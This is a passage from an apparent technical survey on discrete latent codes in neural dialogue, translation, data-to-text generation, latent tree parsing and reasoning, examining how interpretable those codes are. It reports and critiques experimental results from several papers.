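In casual conversation, the policy network's most probable code matched the one inferred from the human utterance 32% to 48% of the time. On the system's turns in the in-car dialogues, it matched 52.4% of the time for reconstruction codes and 82.1% for context codes. The perplexity in casual conversation was between 3.7 and 4.5, equivalent to choosing among about four equally likely options. That would be impressive if the network were choosing among 125 codes, but little better than guessing if it were choosing the value of a single five-way variable. The description of the experiment doesn't give the number of options.

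Context codes were easier to predict on all three datasets but had lower attribute accuracy. Their predictability is unsurprising, because these codes group utterances by the situations in which they occur. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two kinds of code depends on the interpretability one needs. But a decision variable has to do well on both measures, because the system must choose it from the context and then act on it.

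A fitting code does not guarantee a fitting reply. In one printed example, the user asks where a friend lives. With reconstruction codes, the policy gives a probability of 0.34 to a code named for giving location information. One reply under this code gives an address for Tom, and another gives the distance to a Comfort Inn. Both match the code's name, but only the first could answer the question. The next code, with a probability of 0.22, produces the user's own home address.

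### What a classifier and a person can read

Hudeček and Dušek had in mind a call centre with many recorded conversations and a log of database queries but no money for annotation. Their model learned from such conversations and queries alone. It represents each system turn by a code of ten variables, each with twenty possible values. In the basic version, the decoder starts from this code and has no direct access to the user's words, so everything the reply takes from the conversation has to pass through the code.

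They trained a decision tree to predict the system's action from the code. Each branch of the tree depends on a yes-or-no test of one variable's value, and each path ends in an action such as making an offer or giving details. CamRest676 has no action labels, so they wrote rules to label the actions. They also had an expert read sample replies for each code and assign an action to the whole code, then tested this mapping on new dialogues.

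| Method on CamRest676 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common action | 41.7% |
| The expert's mapping from codes to actions | 58.7% |
| Tree using the codes, decoder with attention | 61.6% |
| Tree using GPT-2's internal vectors | 65.0% |
| Tree using the codes, basic decoder | 75.3% |

A tree limited to four questions still reached 73%, so a short set of rules captures most of what the codes reveal about actions. However, the tree learned these rules from labelled examples. The expert's result comes closer to testing what Wen and colleagues promised in 2017, that a person could tell what a code means from the replies it produces. By that measure the codes were partly readable, since the expert's result was 17 points above that of always guessing the most common action and almost 17 below the tree's.

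Part of the gap arises because the tree could use single variables, whereas the expert had to label complete combinations. There are 20¹⁰ possible combinations, so a sample can't cover every one that might occur later. An expert who could study one variable at a time might have done better.

Simple rules extract the action more easily from the discrete codes than from the vectors of GPT-2, an earlier pretrained language model. This doesn't show that GPT-2's vectors contain less information about the action. The comparison uses a tree that splits on one coordinate at a time, which suits categorical variables particularly well. GPT-2 may spread the same information over hundreds of coordinates, which a linear classifier could combine but such a tree can't.

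Hudeček and Dušek report homogeneity scores for a stronger baseline than chance. They encoded each utterance as a continuous vector with a pretrained sentence encoder and grouped the vectors with k-means.

| Grouping | Actions, CamRest676 | Actions, MultiWOZ | Domains, MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Clustered sentence vectors | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Random groups | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

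On the small restaurant corpus, the codes match human actions much better than the clusters do, but this difference nearly disappears on MultiWOZ, which covers seven domains. An ordinary clustering algorithm can therefore group similar actions on MultiWOZ about as well as a latent variable model. Unlike the codes, however, the clusters are not used to produce replies.

Even the advantage on CamRest676 is a little uncertain. Hudeček and Dušek write that they chose homogeneity because it doesn't depend on the number of labels, but smaller groups tend to score higher. The comparison is therefore fair only if k-means produced about as many clusters as the model used codes, and the paper's description of the baseline doesn't give the number of clusters.

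### Attention as a way around the codes

In a second version, the decoder could attend to the user's words while generating a reply. On CamRest676, this raised BLEU from 15.1 to 17.1 but lowered the accuracy of the decision tree from 75.3% to 61.6% and the mutual information between codes and replies from 0.34 to 0.22. Hudeček and Dušek explain that attention bypasses the codes, so the decoder no longer needs them to store information.

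Attention helped more than the BLEU scores suggest. Among replies that mentioned a restaurant or another entity, the share naming a correct one rose from 24% to 81%. Ten categorical variables can't easily hold every restaurant name and telephone number, and nobody would want a separate code for each. It makes sense for a code to determine that the system gives a phone number and for another part of the network to supply the digits.

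But attention doesn't enforce this division, because a decoder that can look up the restaurant's name in the conversation can also work out from it whether to make an offer or ask a question. LIDM used placeholders so that its decoder didn't have to produce names and numbers. Another solution would be a mechanism that can only copy values. Hudeček and Dušek mention both as alternatives.

In one of their printed dialogues, from the version with attention, the system chooses the right action but names the wrong restaurant. The user wants a moderately priced Italian restaurant and the database returns Pizza Express, but the system offers a Pizza Hut in Cherry Hinton. A monitor that displayed only the action would not show this error, because making an offer was correct.

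The basic version performed far worse than systems trained with full annotation. Its success rate was 28% on CamRest676 and 10% on MultiWOZ, compared with 73% and 85% for a supervised system. The supervised system had labels for every turn and built on a pretrained language model, so the gap doesn't show how much using codes hurts performance. Still, the most readable codes came from a system that usually failed at its task. Hudeček and Dušek call the system very hard to control and not ready for tests with real users.

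Using more variables improved the wording of the replies. On a version of CamRest676 with placeholders, BLEU was 25.2 with one twenty-way variable and 29.8 with twelve. The best LIDM had scored 24.6, so only twenty codes, learned without labels, were enough to match it. These scores measure the quality of the replies, not how easily people could interpret the smaller set of codes. Hudeček and Dušek expect interpretation to become harder as the number of actions grows.

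### Large language models as decoders

The dialogue model of Hudeček and Dušek has about seven million parameters. A large pretrained language model, by contrast, can write a good reply without any code, and the ELBO then stops rewarding informative codes. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, make this argument precise for a pretrained model p(y | x), which answers a problem x with a solution y. They add a policy network and a latent variable z. If the new decoder reproduces p(y | x) for every z, it preserves the model's behaviour and attains the best possible value of the ELBO. Training also begins close to this optimum, because the decoder starts as a copy of the pretrained model.

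They tested this with Qwen2.5 language models on six kinds of algorithmic problem, such as sorting a list or finding a path through a grid. Each problem can be solved by several methods, and a program can tell which one the model used. Before they added z, a linear probe could often predict the method from the model's internal state. Training with the ELBO preserved the model's answers but left z unused or unrelated to the method, so the method was still not encoded in a variable that anyone could set.

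Altabaa and Lafferty's remedy is to give more weight to tokens with high surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability under the original model. In a worked solution, the first step may settle which sorting algorithm follows, and most later tokens are then nearly certain. An ordinary objective weights all tokens equally, so the few that matter for the method have little influence. They also measure the improvement as a fraction of the original model's loss, because the absolute improvement would be small compared with the KL penalty. When they reversed the weights to favour predictable tokens, z corresponded less well to the methods.

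To test whether a value of z keeps its meaning, they drew it for one problem, reused it for a related one, and checked whether the model applied the same method to both. With the new objective, it often did. Across different kinds of problem, however, the same region of the latent space could stand for unrelated methods, so interpreting it required knowing the type of task. Zhao and colleagues had tried to exclude this context-dependence, although here the meaning changes between tasks rather than with every input. The variable is also Gaussian rather than discrete. It is unclear whether the method works on problems without a known list of solutions.

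*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) describes a similar effect with another continuous latent variable. Different latent samples for the same programming problem often led to programs that used different algorithms, many of them correct. A decoder can translate the samples into text, but the paper does not treat that text as a faithful explanation of the model's computation.

Fleuret's Free Transformer trains the decoder and its codes together from the beginning instead of starting from a pretrained model. To prevent collapse, Fleuret uses "free bits", an allowance κ of information per token that carries no penalty. When the allowance was four bits, the encoder passed the tokens themselves through the code, and benchmark performance fell sharply. This is probably because the ordinary model with eight billion parameters needed only about 2.6 bits to predict a token, so a four-bit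 code could identify the token.

With smaller allowances, raising κ reduced the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats per token, from a total of roughly 1.8. Although the decoder seems to have gained little from the extra information at each token, the reduction adds up to about 14 bits over a thousand tokens. That would be enough for a few decisions about the text as a whole, if the information were of that kind.

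The benchmark results suggest some benefit. Each model in the table has eight billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The one-bit column comes from the slides of a talk by Fleuret.

| Benchmark | Ordinary Transformer | Half a bit | One bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 26.8% | 29.9% | 26.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.1% | 33.1% | 34.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.2% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
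| CommonsenseQA | 70.7% | 74.8% | 71.3% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 71.3% | 72.5% | 81.4% |
| Natural Questions | 24.8% | 24.7% | 24.5% |

The gains are uneven, and the scores varied a lot during training. The ordinary model ended at 71.3% on BoolQ but had averaged 75.5% over the last third of its training. Fleuret notes that the effect at very large scale is unclear. The only experiment that directly examined what the codes encode used artificial strings of letters and punctuation. The benchmarks don't show whether a code in the large model ever stands for something like a hostile review or a proof by contradiction.

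Free bits may also suit some architectures better than others. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) concerns a model that predicts the representation of one part of an image from another part. It argues that forcing information into z helps when the decoder has no other source, but adds noise when the decoder has a strong alternative. A language model always has such an alternative in the preceding tokens. The objection applies less to Fleuret's version because it lets the model use its free bits without requiring it to.

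Collapse can also be partial. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that some dimensions of a continuous latent vector turned into pure noise while the rest still carried the text. The noise disrupted the training of the language model that predicted these vectors. Total mutual information can hide partial collapse, so checking each variable separately is useful.

Researchers have also added discrete codes to pretrained models without using the ELBO. For the Discrete Latent Reasoning system, Chang and colleagues first freeze the language model and train only small connecting layers, so that the model can continue a written solution from a sequence of codes. The model then learns to produce codes itself. No KL term penalizes information in the codes, and the first stage trains the connecting layers to make the codes useful to the frozen model.

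In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026), Li, Lang and colleagues built the closest successor to the dialogue systems. They adapted Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images and text, to choose one of 128 codes before each token. An inference network infers the code from the preceding text and the next token, and the decoder learns to predict that token from the code and the preceding text. A policy network then learns to predict the inferred codes without access to the next token. During reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues froze the decoder and trained only the policy, as Wen and colleagues had done in 2017.

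On role-playing and personalised conversation, this method scored about 4% higher on average than token-level reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge. It also beat systems without reinforcement learning. A frozen decoder could not have improved this way if it ignored its codes, so large pretrained decoders can use discrete codes.

Many of the codes could stand for little more than groups of likely next words. A choice among 128 codes can hold seven bits, more than Fleuret's ordinary model needed for a whole token, and the objective does not penalize the information the codes carry. Replies in these tasks also average about 200 tokens, so each is generated from about 200 successive codes, and no single code has to represent the purpose of the reply.

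## Discrete structure in translation, text generation and parsing

A code that covers only a few tokens can be useful even if nobody can say what it means. *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models Using Discrete Latent Variables* (Kaiser, Roy and colleagues, 2018) uses such codes to speed up machine translation. An ordinary translation model takes forty steps to write a forty-token sentence. This model uses one code for every eight tokens, so a policy network predicts five codes one after another from the source sentence, and the decoder then writes all forty tokens at once.

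When a decoder writes all the tokens at once, no token can depend on the choice of another. Suppose "good luck" can become "viel Glück" or "alles Gute" in German, with equal probability. If the decoder picks each word independently, half its outputs will be mixtures such as "viel Gute". A code that selects one of the two phrases prevents this, so the output depends heavily on the codes.

The codes are discrete so that the same kind of network that predicts tokens can predict them. Kaiser and colleagues report that predicting continuous representations worked less well in their setting. On English–German translation, their model scored 19.8 BLEU and took 105 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 22.7 BLEU and 408 milliseconds for an ordinary Transformer without beam search. Roy and colleagues later reached 26.7 BLEU at 3.3 times the speed of their own ordinary model, which scored 27.0.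 Much of the gain in BLEU came from training on translations produced by another model.

A model may use only a small fraction of its available codes. With plain vector quantization and 65,536 codes, the model used only 5% of them and scored 2.78 BLEU. A codebook vector that is near many encoder outputs moves closer to them, while the others never improve. Kaiser and colleagues therefore split each encoder output into two halves and gave each half its own codebook of 256 vectors. The model then used 74.5% of the 65,536 possible combinations and scored 19.7 BLEU.

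Neither paper tested whether people could name the codes. Roy and colleagues suggest in their introduction that discrete models could make representations far more interpretable, but they measured translation quality, speed and image modelling. There is little reason to expect each code to have a simple meaning, because it has to supply whatever eight neighbouring tokens need to fit together, which is probably a mixture of word choice, word order and grammar.

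### One component for each way of translating

In *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation*, Shen, Ott and colleagues (2019) used a single variable with three or ten values, which they call mixture components, to choose among whole translations. During training, their preferred version assigns each human translation to the component that gives it the highest probability, then trains that component on it. All components have equal prior probability for every source sentence, and the system generates one translation with each.

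Small changes to this procedure make the variable useless. The table compares three designs, each with three components. Similarity is the BLEU score of the system's translations against one another, so identical translations would score 100.

| Design | BLEU of each component | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decoders, new assignments at every step | 25.7, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Shared decoder, each sentence divided among components, new assignments after each pass through the data | 25.7, 25.5, 25.3 | 91.7 |
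| Shared decoder, each sentence given to one component, new assignments at every step | 25.6, 24.4, 21.3 | 53.1 |

In the first design, a component that starts out slightly better receives nearly all the sentences, and the other two never learn to translate. In the second, all three learn nearly the same thing, a failure called posterior collapse. Shen and colleagues suspect that the random initial assignments last too long for the components to specialise.

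Even the third design collapsed under ordinary dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. In a test with two components, a dropout rate of 10% changed which component was best for 42% of sentences at the start of training, making the assignments too random for the components to specialise. Switching dropout off while assigning sentences to components reduced the similarity from 87.6 to 53.1. A Gaussian latent variable trained with the ELBO did no better than the collapsed mixtures, even with KL annealing.

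Some of the working components had a recognisable style. Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so a translator into English often has to choose one. Component 1 used "was", "were" and "had" more than three times as often as component 3, which used "has" and "says" more than twice as often as component 1. For the same source sentence, one translation begins "It was a huge job" and another "This is a huge job". Changing only the component is an intervention with the context held fixed.

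Shen and colleagues also report preferences for "this" or "that" and for "per cent" or "%". The last preference looks less reliable because, if the printed translations are in the order of the components, the third component uses "per cent" in one example and "%" in another. The evidence consists of word counts and selected sentences, and no judges tried to predict a component's style on new sentences. Shen and colleagues trained each design five times and found that quality and similarity varied little for the good designs, but they don't report whether one component specialised in the past tense every time.

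The system uses all its components for every source sentence, so the components are also not decisions based on that sentence. An earlier paper, *Sequence to Sequence Mixture Model for Diverse Machine Translation* (2018), also gave its four components equal weights, but described a plan to learn the weights because some components may suit a sentence better than others. Shen and colleagues tried learned weights and found that average BLEU fell from 62.6 to 60.3 on their multiple-reference test. But this average includes translations from components that the learned weights would rarely select, so it is a poor measure of how well those weights would select a single translation.

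### Templates made of hidden states

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2018) wanted a system whose sentence plans people could read and change. The model in *Learning Neural Templates for Text Generation* takes a small table of data, such as a restaurant's name, area and customer rating, and writes a description. Its decoder is a hidden semi-Markov model, which builds a sentence from segments of one to four words. For each segment, the decoder chooses a hidden state based on the previous state and the kinds of data in the table. A recurrent network then writes the segment for that state, copying words from the table where needed.

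For a sentence with segments y₁, …, y_S and states z₁, …, z_S, the probability is

p(y, z | x) = ∏ₛ p(zₛ | zₛ₋₁, x) · p(lₛ) · p(yₛ | zₛ, lₛ, x)

Here x is the table and lₛ is the length of segment s, with all four lengths equally likely. In the basic version, the words of a segment don't depend on those of earlier segments, so an efficient algorithm can sum over every division of the sentence and every sequence of states. Training therefore maximises the exact likelihood, without an inference network or the sampling noise that affected LIDM.

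After training, the researchers find the most probable states for each training sentence. One sentence begins as follows, with the state's number after each segment:

[The Golden Palace] 55, [is a] 59, [coffee shop] 12, [providing] 3, [Indian] 50, [food] 1

The complete sequence of states is a template. Wiseman and colleagues keep the 100 most common templates, generate a description of a new restaurant with each, and select the most probable result. A user can instead pick another template, such as one that leaves out the customer rating. The system writes candidate sentences before it selects a template, so the automatic choice is not quite made before the output.

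The paper measures how well states match the table's fields using purity, the percentage of a state's words that come from its most common field. It includes only states whose words came mostly from the table. Average purity was 81.7% for restaurants. For biographies based on Wikipedia data it was only 37.5%, but there were about 1,700 fields and at most 135 states, so many fields had to share a state. The paper gives no chance level for either figure.

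Changing the template shows where the names of states are inaccurate. The data for the restaurant Travellers Rest Beefeater contain no type of food, but templates with state 50, which supplied "Indian" above, produce "serves 3 star food" and "providing riverside food". The name "type of food" would be wrong for this state in both cases. State 50 seems to stand for the position before "food", and it matches the food field only when the data contain one to copy.

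Making the states readable lowered output quality somewhat. The basic model scored 55.2 BLEU on the restaurant test data, compared with 65.9 for an ordinary encoder–decoder system. Letting each word depend on all earlier words raised the score to 59.8 and lowered purity by only half a point. In Hudeček and Dušek's dialogue model, by contrast, giving the decoder direct access to the user's words made the codes much less informative about actions.

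### Tying states to known fields

Li and Rush (2020) removed the restrictions on the decoder in *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation*. Their decoder chooses a state before each word and can use all earlier words and states. Such a decoder has little need for readable states, so they changed the training objective to

ELBO − λR

where R is a penalty for states that do not match the table and λ is its weight. Each field has its own state. If a restaurant is near Clare Hall and the description contains the words "Clare Hall", the inference network should assign them the state for "near". If it does so with probability 0.7, the penalty is 0.3. Two further penalties discourage using a field's state for other words and encourage using it once when the field is present.

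A simple text match between table and description supplies these alignments, so nobody has to label the words by hand. Treating the matches as certain labels worked less well, as the BLEU scores on the restaurant validation data show:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No states | 70.8 |
| States without constraints | 69.1 |
| States with fixed labels | 69.4 |
| States with penalties | 72.9 |

Li and Rush found that fixed labels were often wrong when two fields had the same value. On the test data, the version with penalties scored 67.1, more than seven points above the better of Wiseman and colleagues' models. On the biographies, a version that learned which fields should share a state scored 44.2, slightly below the 44.7 for a version with fixed assignments.

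With penalties, every word that the restaurant system generated under a field's state matched that field, compared with 83% for biographies. These scores use the same text match that guided training, so they can't show whether a state would also be used for paraphrases of its field. Li and Rush give the example of "cheap" for a price under ten dollars, which their alignment rule misses.

On the restaurant data, adding the constraints lowered the divergence between the inference network and the policy from 19.8 to 12.8 and made the decoder worse at reconstructing the text from the states, so the constraints did not work by making the states carry more information. The unconstrained model already used its states heavily, but users had no indication of what the states stood for, and a remedy for posterior collapse alone would not have provided one.

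Even a correctly labelled state controls only part of what the generated text says. When Li and Rush forced the decoder to follow different state sequences for a coffee shop called Clowns, near Clare Hall, one output was "Clare Hall is a 5 star coffee shop near to Clowns", which mentions both places but reverses their roles.

### Trees learned from a classification task

Parsing offers a stricter test because linguists have already worked out which words belong together. In "I saw the man with the telescope", the last three words can belong with "the man", who then has the telescope, or with "saw", in which case I used it. A parse tree distinguishes the two readings by showing which words combine first. A latent tree model chooses a parse tree for each sentence and merges word vectors in that order until one vector represents the whole sentence. It is trained only on a task, without being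 shown correct trees.

These models encode sentences rather than generate them, so their trees are decisions about how to process text. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) examined two of them in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RL-SPINN builds its tree from left to right and learns with REINFORCE. ST-Gumbel repeatedly merges the highest-scoring pair of neighbouring words or phrases and learns with the straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax.

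F1 measures how similar two trees are by combining the share of the first tree's word groups found in the second with the share of the second tree's groups found in the first. For example, one tree for "the cat sat down" has the groups "the cat" and "sat down", and another has "the cat" and "the cat sat". Leaving out the whole sentence, each tree has two groups and they share one, so F1 is 50 out of 100. One can use F1 to compare a model's trees with those in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences parsed by hand, or to compare the trees from different training runs.

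| Source of the trees | Task accuracy (%) | F1 with the treebank | F1 between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trees (LSTM) | 69.1 | – | – |
| Model trained to parse | 68.1 | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5 | 19.0 | 49.9 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 13.2 | 92.7 |
| Random trees | 68.0 | 21.3 | 32.6 |
| Balanced trees | 68.2 | 21.3 | 100 |

The accuracies are from the best of five runs on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of text. The F1 scores are averages. ST-Gumbel was the most accurate model, but its trees matched the treebank slightly less well than random trees did.

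RL-SPINN's runs agreed with one another almost perfectly because nearly all its trees followed a trivial left-branching pattern, merging the first two words, then adding the third, then the fourth, and so on. Its trees had an F1 of 95 against this pattern. Agreement across restarts is therefore weak evidence of meaningful structure unless one rules out trivial patterns like this one.

The treebank reflects only one theory of grammar, so Williams and colleagues also looked for other regularities in ST-Gumbel's trees. The model joined negation words such as "not" to the next word in about 67% of cases, compared with 34% for random trees. This often makes sense, but it also produces groups such as "not at" in "not at all". In 77% of sentences, the model joined the first two words, whatever they were. It also grouped "discussed the", which is not a phrase in any standard theory. Williams and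 colleagues found no recognisable grammar in the trees.

Good performance did not imply readable structure because the task does little to push a model toward the right trees. As the row for random trees shows, a model can reach 68.0% without them. In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) also replaced parse trees with balanced, left-branching or right-branching ones, and got competitive or better results on all ten tasks they tried. They found that tree models do better when crucial words are close to the final representation. Shallow trees have this advantage whether or not they follow grammar, and ST-Gumbel's trees were shallower than those of a conventional parser.

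### A task that requires the right tree

Another possible explanation was that the models could not learn to parse at all. Nangia and Bowman (2018) distinguished between the two explanations with *ListOps*, a set of nested arithmetic problems such as [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0], whose answer is 9. A model that merges the symbols in the right order can solve them easily. Given the correct trees, a small network reached 98.7% accuracy. RL-SPINN averaged 60.7% and ST-Gumbel 57.6%, while an LSTM without trees averaged 71.5%.

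Agreement between runs was 30.8 for RL-SPINN and 32.3 for ST-Gumbel, close to the 30.1 for random trees. One run of RL-SPINN had an F1 of 71.1 with the correct trees, and another had 18.5. The models therefore failed even when the right structure would have helped them greatly.

In *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019) traced much of this failure to training. The network that merges vectors usually learns faster than the parser and adapts to whatever trees the parser produces early on. Better trees then bring little immediate benefit, so the parser stops exploring. Havrylov et al. gave the two parts separate parameters and let the parser make several updates at a time, each limited in size. They also compared each sampled tree's result with that of the parser's current best tree for the same problem, so that long, difficult problems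 did not distort the learning signal.

With all these changes, accuracy on ListOps averaged 99.2% over five runs. Accuracy was only 64.0% with the current best tree as a baseline but no limited updates, and 66.5% with limited updates but no baseline. The model also lost little accuracy on problems several times longer than those in training, which suggests it learned the rule for grouping symbols.

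On ordinary language, the same method reached 70.7% accuracy on MultiNLI but did not learn grammatical structure. Two of the four models produced left-branching trees. Elsewhere, the parser's scores did not strongly favor any one tree, and the trees it produced were nearly balanced. Better training had made it possible to learn a useful tree, but the language task still did not require one.

Predicting words provides a stronger training signal for learning syntax. *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (2018) re-examined PRPN, a language model with latent trees, and called it the first clear success for latent tree learning with neural networks. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) confirmed that PRPN's trees match treebanks better than right-branching trees do, and found the same for a second model trained to generate sentences. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free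 Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019) improved results in both English and Chinese with a model that learns explicit grammar rules. It also found that PRPN was particularly consistent across runs and that different models were better at finding different kinds of phrase.

Results are not this consistent on every task. *Inducing Constituency Trees through Neural Machine Translation* (2019) used PRPN and a similar model as translation decoders. The models learned reasonably plausible trees, at least as good as those from language modelling, but the paper reports "alarming" variance between runs in their agreement with the correct parses.

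More recent work supports the idea that generation benefits from real syntax. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) tested a Transformer that generates the brackets of a parse tree along with the words. Replacing real parse trees with left- or right-branching ones made its predictions worse and its performance on grammar tests much worse. These trivial trees had brackets too, so the extra brackets alone could not explain the benefit. A parser supplied the real trees, so the result shows that syntax helps predict text but not that the model would discover syntax itself.

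### What made the structure readable

Comparing results within a single method is especially informative because the latent variable is equally discrete in each case. In two such comparisons, readability depended on the data and the task. Wiseman and colleagues' states matched the fields of restaurant data far better than those of biographies. Havrylov and colleagues' parser apparently produced the correct trees for arithmetic but only trivial ones for sentences.

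Kaiser and colleagues' decoder needed codes to coordinate its words, but the codes still had no obvious names. States were easier to interpret when the missing information already had a name. The Chinese source often left out the tense, so a component could supply it. Similarly, a segment of a restaurant description often had to contain the value of one field. The task of judging whether one sentence follows from another had no comparable missing information for grammar to supply.

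States are also easier to label in text generation from tables than in dialogue. The words "Clare Hall" appear in both the table and the description, so a simple text match can identify which state they should have. The words of an apology aren't copied from a record of the speaker's intention, so a dialogue system needs another source of intention labels, such as LIDM's clusters of content words.

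## Categories shaped by clusters and by human labels

A code can get its meaning from a clustering algorithm, as LIDM's codes did, or from people who label some of the data. A person has to name each cluster afterwards, and the name may not fit. Human labels provide the names in advance, but a model can still start using a labelled code for things the label doesn't cover.

### Four replies and two groupings

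A clustering algorithm groups examples by whatever features it receives. Suppose it receives the content words of four replies, with placeholders for specific values, roughly as in LIDM:

| Reply | Content words | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do you need the phone number? | need, phone, number | Offers a detail |
| 2. The phone number is 555 0142. | phone, number, placeholder for the number | Gives a detail |
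| 3. Do you need the address? | need, address | Offers a detail |
| 4. The address is 12 Mill Lane. | address, placeholder for the address | Gives a detail |

One measure of the similarity of two replies is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It is 0.5 for replies 1 and 2, 0.33 for replies 3 and 4, and 0.25 for replies 1 and 3, which share only "need". Replies 2 and 4 share no words. The algorithm therefore forms one cluster about phone numbers and another about addresses. Given only each reply's first word and final punctuation mark, it would instead have put the two offers in one cluster and the two answers in the other.

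Both groupings are easy to name, but the content clusters have a homogeneity of zero with respect to what the replies do, since each contains one offer and one answer. If a dialogue system used these clusters as codes, an operator could choose the subject of a reply but not whether the system offers to give the detail or just gives it.

### Categories for steps of reasoning

Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) compared named categories with clusters in *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*. They fine-tuned language models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, inserting new vocabulary items, called planning tokens, before each step of a solution. The model learns to generate the planning tokens and then the step, so it serves as both policy network and decoder.

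Before fine-tuning, a separate procedure has to assign a category to every step in the training data. The simplest version uses the step's arithmetic operator (plus, minus, times or divided by) as the category. A second runs k-means on vectors that a language model computes for the steps. A third, called SQ-VAE, trains an autoencoder to reconstruct each vector from a weighted mixture of a few cluster centres, and assigns the step to the centre with the most weight.

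Extra tokens might help just by giving the model more computation before each step. To control for this, the researchers also trained models with the same tokens before every step. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Tokens before each step | Phi 1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Llama 2 (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 38.2 | 44.6 |
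| The same tokens every time | 15.4 | 38.5 | 47.9 |
| Arithmetic operators | 15.0 | 39.5 | 41.9 |
| k-means clusters | 14.5 | 39.1 | 49.6 |
| SQ-VAE clusters | 15.8 | 40.0 | 50.6 |

SQ-VAE did best with every model, but most of the improvement for Phi 1.5 came from the extra tokens alone. With the smaller Llama model, SQ-VAE beat the operators by half a point, or about seven of the 1,319 test problems. On GSM8K, k-means beat the operators only with the largest model, although Wang and colleagues write that both kinds of cluster consistently do so. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, k-means beat the operators with all three models.

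Operators are also a poor stand-in for human categories in general. A step can double a number by adding it to itself or by multiplying it by two, and the two versions get different tokens. Wang and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that operators can't describe steps in problems without arithmetic. Clusters can describe those steps too. On StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, SQ-VAE raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy from 58.4% to 62.8%, while identical tokens raised it only to 59.1%.

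The researchers also chose the number of categories. With k-means and the smaller Llama model, accuracy on GSM8K was 37.9% with three clusters, 39.9% with seven and 36.7% with ten.

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of cluster by training simple classifiers to predict a step's category from its text. Using 2,000 sentences from each of five categories, they found that SQ-VAE's categories were clearly easier to predict than those from k-means. They take this as a sign of better planning categories. It could also mean that SQ-VAE's categories depend more on the step itself, since the classifiers received only the sentence, while the clustered vectors also reflected the question and the earlier steps. Either way, people may not agree on a name for a category that a classifier can predict. Nobody tried to name these clusters, and Wang and colleagues call them less interpretable than the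 operators.

### Removing the subject of the question

When a reasoning step's vector reflects the whole question, clustering can group questions instead of reasoning steps. *CIRF* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average vector of all steps in a solution from each step's vector in that solution.

Suppose each step is a point whose first coordinate reflects the subject and whose second reflects the operation. A problem about apples has an addition at (4, 1) and a subtraction at (4, −1), and a problem about trains has an addition at (−4, 1) and a subtraction at (−4, −1). The two problems are eight units apart, while the two operations are only two units apart, so k-means with two clusters separates apples from trains. Subtracting the apple average, (4, 0), from the apple steps moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). Subtracting the train average, (−4, 0), from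 the train steps moves them to the same two points, so k-means now separates addition from subtraction.

CIRF goes further than planning tokens by replacing written reasoning with codes. A language model produces one code per step, followed by a short result where needed, and then the answer. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B used about four codes per problem and solved 71.2% of the problems. With written reasoning, it used 195 tokens per problem and solved 90.7%.

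Lee and colleagues used adjusted mutual information to measure how much the codes depended on the question. This measure is 0 when two groupings agree no more than expected by chance. They also trained a model for each way of preparing the vectors and averaged each model's accuracy over five sets of problems.

| Vectors used to assign codes | Dependence on the question | Average accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
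|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 68.4% | 35.3% |
| Unchanged | 0.113 | 76.2% | 42.1% |
| Question's own vector subtracted | 0.043 | 83.5% | 69.0% |
| Average of the solution's steps subtracted | 0.000 | 84.4% | 71.2% |

The zero in the last row is partly a result of the subtraction, which makes the steps of one solution add up to zero. The steps therefore point in different directions and tend to receive different codes, whatever those codes mean. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the codes became more useful.

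Subtracting the average can also cause errors, because it removes whatever the steps of a solution have in common, including a shared operation. Suppose the apple problem has two additions, at (4, 1.2) and (4, 0.8). Subtracting their average, (4, 1), leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), so the second addition is now closer to the subtraction code than to the addition code. This may be rare with real vectors, which have thousands of coordinates.

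Lee and colleagues name five frequent codes: choosing an answer, commonsense, multiplication or division, addition, and subtraction. They conclude that the codes capture reusable operations rather than surface patterns. Their evidence is three example steps per code. All three addition examples contain a plus sign, and all the examples for "multiplication or division" are multiplications. "Commonsense" covers statements about attics, beaches and army captains, and the label might fit almost any statement of fact. A fairer test would include steps that describe addition in words, and would have people check whether the names fit randomly chosen steps.

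### Clusters that resist naming

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a check of this kind in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* and decided not to name their clusters. They studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door. The model reasoned in writing before each move, and the researchers sorted its sentences into 12 k-means clusters based on its internal activations. A language model separately labelled sentences by function, such as reading the grid, solving the problem or stating a conclusion.

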